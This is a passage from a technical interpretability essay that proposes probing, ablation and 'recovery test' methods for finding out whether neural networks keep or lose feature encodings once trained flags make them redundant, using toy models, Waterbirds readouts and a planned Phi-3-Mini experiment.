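When the flag is perfect, the other activations can't add information about the feature, even if they hold a copy of it. The conditional measure therefore can't detect a redundant encoding, and researchers need the ordinary probe for that. In the last row, the ordinary probe would do no better than guessing, even though the other activations can correct every error in the flag. A network could depend heavily on such a mark.

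Researchers can estimate the conditional quantity by training one probe on the flag alone and another on the flag plus everything else, then comparing their losses. The second probe must be nonlinear to handle the last row, because the mark means "dogs" when the flag is off and "no dogs" when it is on. Alternatively, they can train separate linear probes on texts with the flag on and texts with the flag off. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes between erasing a feature from all the data at once and erasing it separately within each task group. An activation can have the same average for both labels overall and still separate them perfectly within each group.

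Even if probes on separate parts of a network have low accuracy, a probe on those parts together may recover the feature accurately. Suppose the feature f is 1 on texts about dogs and −1 on others, and n is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If one activation holds f + n and another holds n, the best threshold on the first is right only 54% of the time, and a threshold on the second does no better than guessing. Subtracting the second from the first gives f exactly. If the two activations are in different layers or at different tokens, researchers who probe each layer or token separately will miss the feature, although the network could still combine the two values through attention or the residual stream.

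Probing everything at once requires more labelled examples, because the probe has more inputs. When Cho and colleagues let their probe use 32 dimensions of GPT-2's activations instead of 3, with the same number of labels, the ranking score fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The added dimensions can't have removed any information, so the probe must have fitted noise in them. Plotting probe accuracy against the number of labelled texts would show whether a low score is due to a missing encoding or too few labels.

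### Retraining only the readers

Probes can show that an encoding exists, and ablation can show that the network fails without its signal. Neither shows whether the network could easily use the encoding again. A *recovery test* measures this in three steps:

1. Set the signal to a neutral value everywhere and keep it there.
2. Freeze the weights that write the other encodings.
3. Retrain only the later weights that read them, on the ordinary task.

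If performance recovers quickly when only the later layers are retrained, the earlier layers still encoded the feature and the later layers had stopped using it. If performance recovers slowly, or only once the earlier layers are trained too, the encoding has probably degraded.

The two-layer toy model from earlier shows why. One weight, a, writes the old encoding, and another, b, reads it. After a flag had made the encoding unnecessary, one version of the network ended with a = 1.94 and b = 0. If we remove the flag, freeze a and retrain b, the error e = 1 − ab shrinks to zero at a rate of a², or about 3.75. The other version ended with a = 0 and b = 1.94. Retraining b alone has no effect there, because the gradient on b is a·e = 0.

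By the same equation, the error shrinks 100 times more slowly if the encoding survives at a tenth of its former strength, so a faint encoding can look like a missing one in a short test. Researchers should therefore report the whole recovery curve and compare it with the curve for a network in which every layer can train.

The opposite mistake is to attribute quick recovery to the old encoding when the model has simply relearned the feature, and this can happen in a real transformer. If researchers freeze the first 10 of Phi-3-Mini's 32 layers, the other 22 have enough capacity to learn to detect dogs quickly from scratch, because the activations at layer 10 probably still identify words such as "puppy". One control takes a model that never had flags, erases "dogs" from its layer 10 activations with LEACE, and retrains its later layers in the same way. If the flag model recovers much faster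 than this control, its old encoding probably helped.

The closest precedent for the recovery test is a control by Elazar and colleagues. To check whether removing a property had also destroyed other information, they gave BERT the property's true label as an extra input and retrained only the part of the network after the removal. For parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, higher than before the removal, because the label and the extra training also help an undamaged BERT. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too. The recovery test does not give the label back, so the retrained layers have to find the feature in the frozen activations.

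Gao and colleagues' final training phase, which omitted web domains, resembles a recovery test because brief training restored their model's scores. But every weight could change during that phase, so the recovery doesn't show whether the model had kept its knowledge in the early layers or rebuilt part of it.

### New readers on frozen vision models

Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a Waterbirds classifier that had come to rely on backgrounds, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird. The retrained classifier was competitive with the best methods of the time for reducing reliance on the background. The frozen layers must therefore have already encoded the birds well, and the original last layer had given the background too much weight.

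Retraining the last layer requires pictures in which the bird and background don't match. If they always match, a new last layer is no more likely to rely on the bird than the old one was. Retraining also can't recover a feature that the frozen layers lack. The Waterbirds classifier was pretrained on a large general image collection, so its success is weak evidence about networks that had an easy cue from the start and may never have learned the harder feature.

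Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, removed the need for labelled counterexamples. Their version of Waterbirds had 2,066 training pictures in which the background always matched the bird. They froze DINOv2 and trained a new *readout*, the part that turns the model's activations into an answer. To find the direction v that represents the background, they compared the activations for 64 birds, each shown on land and on water, without using the birds' labels. They then penalised the readout for responding to that direction. In the simplest version, for a linear readout with weights w, training minimises

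task loss + λ·(w·v)²

The penalty is zero only if moving the activations along v leaves the answer unchanged. With this and six similar penalties, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was above 95% for linear readouts and 94% for three-layer readouts. Because the encoder was frozen, the background remained as easy to read from its activations as before.

The same researchers also trained pairs of readouts on a frozen DINOv3, a newer vision model, so that each readout in a pair relied on a different part of the same pictures. They tested the readouts by masking one part at a time and measuring how much the correct class's score fell.

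| Class | Region the first readout should use | Drop when masked | Region the second readout should use | Drop when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | Church | 31% | Trees | 71% |
| Chainsaw | Saw | 63% | Wood | 75% |
| Parachute | Canopy | 29% | Person | 60% |
| Cassette player | Controls | 68% | Speakers | 37% |

Masking the region that the other readout was trained to use never lowered a readout's score much. For example, masking the saw barely changed the score of the readout trained to use the wood, and masking the wood raised the score of the readout trained to use the saw. One readout learned to identify golf balls by the tee when a tee was visible and by the ball otherwise.

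Any probe on DINOv3's activations would give the same result for both readouts in a pair, although the two rely on opposite things. But these readouts needed a penalty to make them ignore part of the picture, so they aren't evidence that ordinary training makes later layers drop an encoding when the network is given a flag.

### Four models to settle the flag question

A better test than Ye and Cui's would compare four versions of Phi-3-Mini:

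- *Untouched*: the original model.
- *Plain*: fine-tuned on the same texts without flags.
- *Loss-only*: fine-tuned with the position loss from the start and no label injection.
- *Injected*: fine-tuned with label injection first and the position loss afterwards, as Ye and Cui did.

Researchers should train the three fine-tuned models on the same texts, in the same order, for the same number of steps. They should then probe the same 3,056 entries in all four models, leaving out the 16 reserved entries even in the models without flags. They should probe early, middle and late layers, using new linear and nonlinear probes, enough labelled texts and the controls described above. For the two models with flags, they should also train probes on the flags alone and on all 3,072 entries, to measure what the other activations add.

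Each kind of fine-tuning needs several runs with different random seeds. If probe accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the difference between the averages of five runs of each kind would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. A drop of 8.8 points, the average that Ye and Cui found beyond their finance control, would be clear, but the 2.7 points for programming would remain doubtful.

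The control features should include some related to the flags, such as horses or veterinary medicine, as well as unrelated ones such as finance. Levy and colleagues found that adding an auxiliary loss for one picture made their networks encode a predictively related picture better and competing pictures worse. Those networks were tiny and partly set their own prediction targets, so a language model may behave differently. Still, a dogs flag could affect how well the model encodes horses, and a finance probe probably wouldn't detect that.

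In the ablation test, researchers would set the flags to several neutral values at every layer and token, and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary texts. They would do the same to the reserved entries of the untouched and plain models to measure how much damage the overwriting itself causes. In the recovery test, they would keep the flags neutral, freeze the first 10 layers and retrain the rest, then repeat the test with no layers frozen.

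The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. "Flag models" means the loss-only and injected models.

| Hypothesis | Probes on the other 3,056 entries | Loss when the flags are neutral | Retraining only the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training texts alone weakened the old encodings | All fine-tuned models equally worse than the untouched one | No special rise in the flag models | Nothing to recover |
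| The flags are accurate but unused | Flag models match the plain model | No special rise | Nothing to recover |
| Later layers use the flags but have a working alternative | Flag models match the plain model | Small rise | Little to recover |
| Later layers stopped reading the old encodings | Flag models match the plain model | Large rise | Fast and nearly complete recovery |
| The old encodings eroded | Flag models worse than the plain model | Large rise | Slow or partial recovery until the early layers also train |

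Some of these can be true together. If the texts weaken an encoding a little and the flags weaken it further, the plain model's results would fall between those of the untouched model and the flag models. Erosion can also be partial, as in the invented network E. The probes would then get worse, but neutral flags would raise the loss only slightly.

The loss-only model matters most for Ye and Cui's broader claim. They expect a model to depend on any signal that reliably supplies a feature in a fixed place, and to lose its alternative encodings, so both flag models should match the last row. The toy model of training instead predicts that the loss-only model should write accurate flags but make little use of them, because a loss on the flags gives later layers no new information and the old encodings already suffice. It predicts that only the injected model should come to depend on its flags,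 because its later layers received better labels than they could compute. If the old encodings erode in the loss-only model too, label injection can't be the cause, and competition for space in the residual stream becomes a much stronger candidate.
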